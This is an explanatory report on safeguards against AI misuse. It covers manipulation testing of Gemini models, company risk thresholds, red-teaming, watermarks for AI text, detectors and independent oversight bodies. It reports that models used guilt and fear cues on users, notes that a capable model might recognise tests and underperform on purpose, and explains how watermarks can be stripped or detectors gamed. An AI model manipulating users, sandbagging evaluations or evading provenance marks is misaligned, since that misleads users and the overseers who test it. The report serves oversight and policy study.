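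The simulated conversations contained far more manipulation than the real ones. Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies when told to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, more than twice the rates with people. The researchers think this is probably because simulated users behave differently from people. The conditions still ranked in the same order, and in a third condition, where Gemini only had to help the user decide, it used cues in 1.9% of replies.

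These tests are therefore more useful for comparing versions of a model than for estimating how often it will manipulate customers. If the cue rate doubles between versions, the developer has good reason to investigate. But the model may have become more persuasive even if the rate is unchanged. Testing with simulated users can't determine whether it has, because they have no savings to lose or opinions to change.

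### Company thresholds

Some AI companies have set capability thresholds at which they would add protections or hold back a model. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and can reasonably be expected to cause extra harm "at severe scale". A lower alert threshold is meant to give the company warning. Google DeepMind describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

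Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's pre-release test of the model that Akbulut and colleagues studied. In the test, which had 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative cues than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only task was to help someone decide. The company found no significant increase in efficacy, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest one, and concluded that the model was not close to the alert threshold. An outside group sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies.

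Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the next version was also below the alert threshold. Its highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 30 of every 100 people changed their minds after reading cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean about 61 did so after talking to the AI. That seems like a large effect, but the model card doesn't give the ratio that would trigger an alert.

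In the release test for Gemini 3 Pro, British participants were asked to sign petitions or donate. When Akbulut and colleagues later tested the same model on investments, they found an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthened preferences. The release test therefore didn't cover the subject in which the model was most influential, though this doesn't prove that the model should have triggered an alert.

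The threshold also does not cover some kinds of harm. It is defined by outcomes, so a model can use more guilt and fear without coming any closer to it. The framework has a second, lower threshold for significant but not severe harm from weapons, but none for manipulation. A chatbot that persuaded thousands of people to take out bad loans might never count as a severe risk.

Other companies have treated the risk differently. OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would rely on other measures, such as a ban on using its models for political campaigning. In 2024, Anthropic measured how persuasive its models were, but the May 2025 version of its scaling policy had no threshold for persuasion.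 xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses.

OpenAI's approach has some merit, because thresholds suit dangers that appear when a model gains a new ability, such as helping someone make a weapon. Models can already persuade people, so the harm depends more on who uses them and for what. But without a regular test, nobody outside the company would know if a new model were twice as persuasive as the last one.

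### Small stakes and volunteers

Researchers can't ethically trick people into ruinous loans to see how well a chatbot sells them. Akbulut and colleagues put only a small bonus at risk, and most people would take more care with their savings than with £1, so the experiments may overstate the danger. They may also understate it, because a bereaved woman at midnight may be far easier to influence than a paid volunteer.

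Researchers could learn more about serious harm from past cases. With permission, they could compare the conversations of people who later complained of being pressured into a purchase with those of similar customers who didn't. This would be less rigorous than an experiment, but it would include the people whom experiments have to leave out.

Akbulut and colleagues also did not test companionship, romance or mental health, which are some of the situations where interpretation might matter most, and they mention highly personalised manipulation only as future work. Their results therefore don't measure how much more influence an AI would gain by reading people well.

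A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The weapons-risk assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The same problem could affect tests of manipulation, especially those with simulated users, whose messages may be easy to tell apart from those of real users.

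### Who chooses the tests

Testers can only look for harms they can imagine. Singh and colleagues describe how Google tried to stop its image generator from showing every chief executive as a white man. The company secretly added words about diversity to users' requests, and in February 2024 the system produced pictures of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers. The fix made sense for office portraits but didn't account for historical context.

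Tests of manipulation could go wrong in a similar way. Experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics helped choose the eight cues. A reminder of what someone owes her parents might count as a guilt trip in one family and as good advice in another. Testers from the communities concerned would notice some of these differences. Public red-teaming events have already included community college students and local election officials.

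Singh and colleagues point out, however, that such events usually let the public examine only finished systems. Widows invited to test a lender's chatbot could report that it mentioned their husbands too often, but they would have had no say in whether a lender should use a chatbot to talk to bereaved people.

The companies also decide what to test and what counts as passing. Google DeepMind defined the manipulation threshold, designed the main test and judged the result. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". The company's researchers did publish their methods in unusual detail, along with results that reflect badly on its product, so others can repeat the experiments on Gemini or a competitor's model. Outside auditors would be better placed than the company to decide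 whether a result should delay a release.

A standard set of tests would make companies easier to compare, but developers would also know exactly what to train for. Singh and colleagues note that military red teams deliberately work outside standard procedures, because an inventive opponent can try things that aren't on a checklist. A regulator could require a few fixed tests and also pay independent testers to look for whatever those tests miss.

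### Scholars on the red team

*Doing AI Differently* expresses hope that humanities scholars will help design interpretive systems, and testing seems an obvious place for them. Scholars who study sermons or advertising should be good at noticing how a text pressures its reader. Shoemaker, who works on language models and literature, argues that literary scholars should join red teams because engineers mostly interpret a model's behaviour to correct its failures. If scholars stay away, he writes, correcting failures will remain the only standard for interpreting these systems.

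Shoemaker gives the example of two researchers who found that GPT-3 responded bizarrely, sometimes with insults, to certain strings of characters. They traced some of the strings to usernames and computer game log files. The leading explanation is that the strings had entered the model's vocabulary but rarely appeared in its training text. A company could simply block them, but the discovery also led people online to ask whether distances between lists of numbers really represent similarities of meaning. He thinks literary scholars could help answer that question.

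He also fears that companies will use scholars' findings to train the next model, so that criticism would help the companies it targets. For example, if a scholar showed that a lender's chatbot quotes a mourning proverb just before it mentions a loan, the lender could remove the proverb, advertise the improvement and keep selling loans to the bereaved.

Removing the proverb would still spare some people a cruel sales pitch. Whether the scholar's work achieves more than that depends largely on her contract. If she can publish her findings, she can also argue that no correction would make the product acceptable, but if the company owns them, it can remove the proverb and ignore the rest.

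### Testing for cultural exploitation and monitoring

Google DeepMind's framework covers three kinds of misuse: weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. It has no threshold for cultural exploitation or invasive monitoring, and the method of Akbulut and colleagues would not transfer easily to either. They could ask participants what they believed before and after a conversation, but when a manager asks a chatbot about an employee's emails, the employee takes no part in the conversation.

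In some ways, monitoring would be easier to test than manipulation. A tester could give a model a set of invented staff emails, ask which employees are likely to join a union, and record whether it refuses and how accurate its answer is. But a union organiser might ask the same question for a good reason. To learn how well a model distinguishes organisers from managers, the tester would have to vary who seems to be asking and why, though a manager could still lie about both.

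Some tests for cultural exploitation need help from the people whose culture is at risk. To find out whether a model will reproduce a chant that only certain families may perform, a tester needs someone from those families to recognise it. If the tester then published the prompts and correct answers, as benchmark makers often do, they would also disclose the chant.

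## Design limits, misuse detection and independent oversight

Adversarial testing can show a developer that its model pressures people, but someone still has to decide how to respond. A propagandist who downloads a model may skip the tests. The other safeguards in *Doing AI Differently* would limit what systems can do, detect misuse once it begins, and let outsiders scrutinise developers and users.

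### Leaving a capability out

In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that inferred emotions from faces. Existing customers of its Face service, which other companies built into their own products, had a year to stop using the feature. Microsoft cited privacy and the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and said the link between expression and feeling doesn't hold across uses, regions and groups of people. It also withdrew features that inferred gender and age, partly because customers could use such labels to deny people services unfairly.

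The withdrawal was narrower than it sounded. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that Microsoft was ending open-ended access for outside developers. Microsoft kept the capability for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. Even a rough answer can help a blind user who wants to know whether a friend is smiling.

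Leaving a capability out of a product mainly reduces invasive monitoring, but it also makes it harder to time manipulation to someone's mood. It requires only the seller's cooperation, but has little effect if competitors keep selling the capability. Call centres that wanted emotion scores in 2023 could still buy them from other companies, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's decision to stop offering them spared many workers from being scored.

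This safeguard is harder to apply to general chatbots. Microsoft could delete a feature that returned the label "anger", but a chatbot names emotions with the same ability it uses to explain a novel or notice that a user is upset. McStay adds in *Soft law for unintentional empathy* that empathy may be incidental to how a system works. A chatbot that softens its tone after a curt message has responded to a feeling without naming it, so a ban on emotion labels would not cover that response.

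### Processing on the device and switching sensors off

A camera in a lorry can detect that the driver is nodding off, sound an alarm and delete the image without sending anything to the haulage company. The company then has no record to use against the driver. This design protects people from monitoring only if the manufacturer builds it and the employer agrees to buy it. Keeping data on the device does little against manipulation, because a companion app that runs entirely on a phone can still detect that its user is lonely and show her messages urging her to stay.

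Whoever controls a device's software decides what data leaves it. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. Human reviewers would examine accounts with enough matches. Critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

A no-sensing mode has to turn the sensor off. In the experiment with hidden heart-rate data, the headset could have kept recording while the chatbot ignored the data, and the operator would still have had it. A camera shutter is better because the user can check it. A voice assistant that needs only someone's words could transcribe them on the phone and discard the audio, which would remove the speaker's tone.

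A chatbot cannot offer such a mode for written text, because it has to read a message to answer it. The closest alternative is to keep no profile and start every conversation afresh. That would stop the widow's question about burial costs from reaching an advertiser a month later, but a lender's chatbot could still exploit it in the same conversation.

The case for these designs is based more on logic than on measured effects. A company can't misuse a reading that nobody took, but outsiders need to inspect a product to know whether it works as its maker describes.

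### Standards for emulated empathy

Emulated empathy is behaviour that resembles understanding or caring about someone's feelings, whether or not the system feels anything. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for it, IEEE 7014, in June 2024. It covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions, and is meant to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. In February 2026, IEEE approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, assistant or similar partner (IEEE, 2026).

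These standards deal with manipulation and, to a lesser extent, monitoring, but companies don't have to follow them. McStay (2025), who chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7014.1, asks in *Emulated Empathy* whether a voluntary standard can counter risks such as manipulation and the commercial use of people's inner lives. His research group, the Emotional AI Lab, presents IEEE 7014.1 as a common account of good practice among a patchwork of new laws on companion chatbots.

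A health service could press companies to follow IEEE 7014.1 by refusing to buy apps that don't meet it, and a legislature could refer to the standard in a law. Without such pressure, a company that profits from making users feel guilty about leaving has little reason to adopt it. The standard is also too recent for anyone to know whether it changes products.

### Account monitoring

Companies that run chatbots use software to search conversations for signs of prohibited use. Investigators then examine the flagged accounts, look for others with the same payment details, network addresses or habits, and close those they consider abusive. This process could detect all four kinds of misuse, because the company may see a fraudster's script, a propagandist's plan, a request to imitate a sacred chant, or a manager's upload of staff emails.

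The company still has to guess the user's purpose. "Summarise how my team feels about the new rota" could come from a considerate manager or from one who wants to identify troublemakers. Published threat reports show that monitoring catches some influence operations, but they can't show what share it misses, and they rarely include the number of innocent users who lose their accounts.

Monitoring for misuse can itself be invasive, because a company has to interpret the private conversations of millions of other people to find one manipulator. In 2024, Anthropic described a partial solution called Clio. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Clio helped expose a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The added privacy lets some misuse through, since a lone fraudster's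 conversations might not form a large enough group to appear.

The EU AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for general-purpose models, has encouraged developers to study how people use their models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the office said in July 2026 that such analysis can complement tests done before release. But developers can't see how someone uses an openly released model on their own computer. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations.

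### Coordinated accounts

Social media companies look for accounts that work together. Investigators can link accounts that share the same articles, reply to the same people or become active at the same times more often than chance would explain, then check whether the same operator runs the linked accounts.

Language models weaken one of the older clues to a fake network, identical wording, because fifty personas can complain about electricity bills in fifty different ways. The operator still has to hide that all fifty accounts date from the same week and promote the same article within minutes of each other. But a union that asks its members to share an article at noon produces a similar pattern, so investigators need evidence that the accounts are fake as well as coordinated. Nobody can calculate a general error rate for detection without knowing how many fake networks exist.

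This method can be used against disinformation, but it depends on the platform's cooperation. It works poorly against three patient personas in a neighbourhood group because they leave few links to find. On an encrypted messaging service, the company can see some account and timing data but can't read their messages.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies content as the output of a particular AI system. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version in its Claude models, which adapts a method from Google DeepMind. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" might both fit, and the model normally picks between them using a random number. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine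 the choice instead. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it.

The mark is easier to detect in longer passages, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the key gives each candidate word a secret score of 0 or 1. A person who doesn't know the key will pick high-scoring words about half the time, while the marked model picks them 65% of the time. In a passage with 200 free choices, the model would pick about 130 high-scoring words. A person would reach 130 by luck in about one passage in 75,000. With only 20 free choices, the model would pick about 13, and a person would reach that number by luck 13% of the time.

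Even with an error rate of one in 75,000, a company that checked 100 million long human-written posts would wrongly flag about 1,300. Claude's real rate may be higher or lower, and GeekWire noted in August 2026 that Anthropic had not published one. United Nations University, however, considers false alarms on human writing less likely than people might expect.

The watermark is weaker in factual passages, where often only one word is correct, and in text that Claude has only proofread. Light editing usually leaves some of the watermark, but replacing every word removes it. GeekWire reports that in tests of similar schemes, researchers could still detect the mark after heavy human paraphrasing if the text was long enough. But CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, mentions a tester who showed that people can deliberately defeat a watermark.

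Images and other files can also carry provenance records. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or an AI system attaches a signed record of where a file came from. The signature reveals later tampering with the record, but a screenshot of the file doesn't include it. A valid record also doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, because a real camera can photograph a staged scene. Ziv (2026) warns in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such systems may give people false confidence in anything marked as genuine.

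### The European duty to mark AI content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that machines can identify it as AI-generated. According to the law firm Reed Smith, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

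A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Signatories use both signed metadata and watermarks, forbid users from deliberately removing the marks, and offer ways to detect them. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, they must also make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027. A fact-checker could then find out which company's detector to use without trying them all.

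According to the European Commission, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers by 18 November 2026. xAI, Midjourney and DeepSeek were not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, and they must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

The exemptions matter a great deal for disinformation. The rules exempt texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because a watermark needs enough text to be detectable. Most social media comments are shorter than that, including the kind that accounts posing as Americans posted about electricity bills. The Commission's guidelines also exempt translations, although Anthropic marks them anyway. A propagandist could write in his own language and get an unmarked translation from a system whose provider relies on the exemption.

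Watermarks are easier to detect in long articles. If the Iranian operators who placed articles in Middle East Monitor had used a model that watermarks its text, an editor with access to the detector might have noticed that the articles were AI-generated. The editor would still have needed to check whether the author existed, since genuine journalists also use chatbots to polish their work.

Tools for detecting the marks on AI-generated content lag behind the marking itself. Soon after the August deadline, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested 13 large providers with the human rights organisation WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the others had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own company's AI. Anthropic offers its text detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, newsrooms, fact-checkers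 and researchers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark while at OpenAI, said he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools.

Companies have a reason to restrict access to detectors, because a propagandist who has one can keep revising a text until it passes. Paul Friedl calls this a "detection dilemma" in *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). He criticises the code for making detectors for images, sound and video public by default, since malicious users have the most to gain there. A better compromise might be to give newsrooms and election officials the most sensitive detectors and everyone else a simpler version.

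### Unmarked models and systems without a key

Much of this system doesn't apply to openly released models. Software adds the kind of watermark Claude uses as it selects each word, so someone who runs an open model on his own computer can use software that doesn't add it. The Commission's guidelines apply the duty to complete open-source systems but not to components such as a model on its own. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes an early draft of the code that suggested building marks into a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. WITNESS (2026) argued that the second draft still needed stronger requirements for open models and better protection of privacy in signed metadata.

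Watermarks are hard to check when many companies host the same open model, even if the companies cooperate. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that each mark the model's output with their own key. A reader who found a suspicious post would have to consult a hundred detectors. The 2027 deadline for shared detection should help with the companies that take part.

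Watermarking only in some regions may leave another gap. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark text generated in the EU, while Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide. If OpenAI keeps to that limit, a propagandist outside Europe could send European readers unmarked text.

When content carries no mark, investigators have to rely on forensic detectors, which look for traces such as favourite phrases or odd shadows. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew a text detector that had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. That year, Stanford researchers found that seven detectors flagged an average of about 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Commercial detectors have improved since, but these errors are a reason for caution when checking writing by the migrants and minorities whom influence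 operations imitate. Friedl argues that the code should have done more to develop forensic tools, because criminals can remove marks or use systems that never add them.

Marking AI-generated content does little against manipulation, cultural exploitation or invasive monitoring. A person who talks to a companion chatbot usually knows it is an AI, and an employer who analyses staff emails may publish nothing that could be marked. A label on the AI-generated Bush Legend would show viewers that the presenter isn't real, but not whose culture the creator borrowed. GeekWire reports the objection that, even for disinformation, a plain AI label doesn't distinguish a thousand fake news videos from a paragraph that a writer has tidied up with AI.

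### Classifiers for manipulative language

A classifier for manipulative language can be used to check a conversation for tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency. It addresses the chatbot's behaviour directly, whereas a watermark shows only where the words came from. In Google DeepMind's tests, such a classifier was reliable only on clear examples.

A tool that detects manipulative replies is more useful for inspecting a suspicious product than for scanning everything. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If 1% of an ordinary assistant's replies are manipulative, 31% of the tool's flags will be correct, compared with 83% for a companion app where 10% of replies are manipulative. A consumer agency could use the tool to choose apps for closer examination, but it would need other evidence before punishing anyone.

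Investigators could study private chats without the company's cooperation if users donated their own conversations. But the volunteers would differ from other users, because people who feel manipulated are more likely to come forward than those who were manipulated without noticing.

### What makes an overseer independent

An overseer may be independent in some ways and not in others. It helps to ask who pays, who controls access to the system, who chooses the questions, and who can stop publication. The answers differ widely between the main kinds of overseer:

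| Overseer | Money | Access | Questions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | Usually the company | By contract | Agreed with the company | By contract |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Mostly voluntary | Set within government priorities | Publishes research; some test results stay private |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Legal powers | Limited to the AI Act | Subject to confidentiality |
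| Vetted platform researchers | Universities and grants | Legal right to some data | Chosen by researchers, within listed risks | Researchers must publish |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Government | Legal right to secret records | Set by law and the commissioner | Prime minister can remove passages |

The clearest experimental evidence on how payment affects auditors' independence comes from pollution audits rather than AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, officials allocated them at random, and other inspectors checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

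The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the source of the money. It still suggests a sensible arrangement for AI, in which companies could pay into a common fund and a regulator could assign auditors to test whether the companies' models manipulate people. An auditor would then have less reason to please a particular company.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, relies less on companies for money but depends on them for early access to their models. Its researchers led the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, which shows that a government institute can publish valuable findings about manipulation. But ministers can change its priorities. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, so the institute is unlikely to spend much time on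 cultural exploitation.

### The EU AI Office and access for researchers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control. Developers who signed it in 2025 agreed to assess these risks for their most advanced models and, in many cases, to use independent external evaluators. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine providers that break the AI Act.

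That is much stronger access than a voluntary agreement provides. But the code describes manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Like Google DeepMind's threshold, this description could exclude a chatbot that pushes a few thousand bereaved people into bad loans. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which wants the European AI industry to grow. No published enforcement decision yet shows how the office would balance that aim against a finding of manipulation.

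Uuk reports that participants at a July 2026 meeting between the AI Office and signatories of the code discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer could consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors had begun to do so. The AI Office said that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. Such a clause could become an easy excuse for deploying a model that manipulates people, because every company can point to a rival whose chatbot is also persuasive.

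Since October 2025, outside researchers have been able to apply under the EU's Digital Services Act for internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platform records could show whether AI personas changed the groups they joined, but researchers would still struggle to study private conversations with chatbots or messages on encrypted services.

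### A safe harbour for outside testers

To test whether a chatbot will help a lender exploit people's grief, a researcher has to ask it to, which may break the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how fear of losing an account or being sued leads researchers to avoid sensitive subjects, delay publication, or share their findings only with close contacts. Companies run access programmes for researchers, but applicants with friends inside a company may find it easier to get in.

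Longpre and colleagues propose that companies protect people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these testers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). To stop fraudsters from posing as researchers, a trusted university or charity could approve testers, or companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

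Progress since 2024 has been uneven. In October that year, the US Copyright Office recommended against a proposal to exempt AI research from the law on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was companies' control of their own services, which an exemption would not change. Signatories to the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI promised not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication for more than 30 working days except in unusual cases.

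That promise covers only models with systemic risk and evaluators who meet the code's conditions. CREATe points out that someone who tests a text watermark by trying to break it could still have their account suspended or be sued for breach of contract, though it doubts that Anthropic would sue. A tester who studies an ordinary companion app has even less protection.

### Controlling models or controlling uses

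Supporters of controlling models point out that a handful of companies build the most capable systems, while millions of people and organisations use them, many in secret. If a developer trains a model not to plead with lonely users, the change reaches every product that relies on that model. Openly released models need controls before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Carmakers have to plan for foreseeable abuse even when the manual forbids it, and supporters ask the same of AI developers.

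The strongest argument for controlling how models are used is that a model often lacks the information needed to tell whether an action is harmful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. A persuasive email may be part of a charity appeal or a fraud, depending on facts outside the text. Restrictions strong enough to stop the fraudster would also hinder the charity. Developers also lack the knowledge and authority to decide what counts as exploitation in a hospital, a workplace or a Māori community.

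Who misuses the system matters more than either general argument. An employer is identifiable and subject to labour law, so regulators can enforce a ban on inferring workers' emotions whichever model it uses. A covert propagandist is hard to identify, so controls on the developer and the platform are more useful. When a companion app learns to make users feel guilty, its maker both trains the system and profits from the result, so a rule can hold the same company responsible for both.

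Cultural exploitation fits neither approach well. If a community objects to the use of its recordings in training, the wrong occurs before the model produces anything or a customer uses it. Controls on data collection would apply at that stage, such as a duty to seek consent from the people who look after the recordings. When a general chatbot quotes a mourning song, how people use the output matters too, because a counsellor and a lender could request the same line.

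### When the government is the misuser

A further weakness in the oversight of state surveillance is that the government using the system may also appoint its overseer. In Britain, judges who work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants, and the commissioner can inspect secret records. But the prime minister appoints the commissioner, on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister, and can remove sensitive passages from the published annual report.

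The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows what such a body can achieve and how easily a government can disable it. In 2014, the board reported that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made no concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation it reviewed. Congress ended this collection the following year. In January 2025, the Trump administration removed three members, leaving one on a board that needs three to act. Funding, access, questions and publication are therefore not enough if the government can dismiss overseers who displease it.

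The 2014 report also came after Edward Snowden's leak had made the programme public. Overseers with security clearances may know about surveillance but not be free to reveal it, so whistleblowers and journalists can inform the public when overseers can't. Independent courts can help too. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's former system of bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. The case had taken eight years, and Britain had already replaced the law.

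Suppliers can act faster. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's data, and in September it cut off some of the unit's services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. But according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data within days of the first story. A government can also punish a supplier that refuses its demands, as the US government's dispute with Anthropic suggests, or avoid relying on a supplier by running an open model on its own computers.

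Limits on what data the state keeps can still protect people after the government changes. If officials delete their copies of visa applicants' social media posts after deciding each case, a future government can't search them with a better model. It could start collecting posts again, but it would have to do so openly or persuade more people to keep the collection secret.
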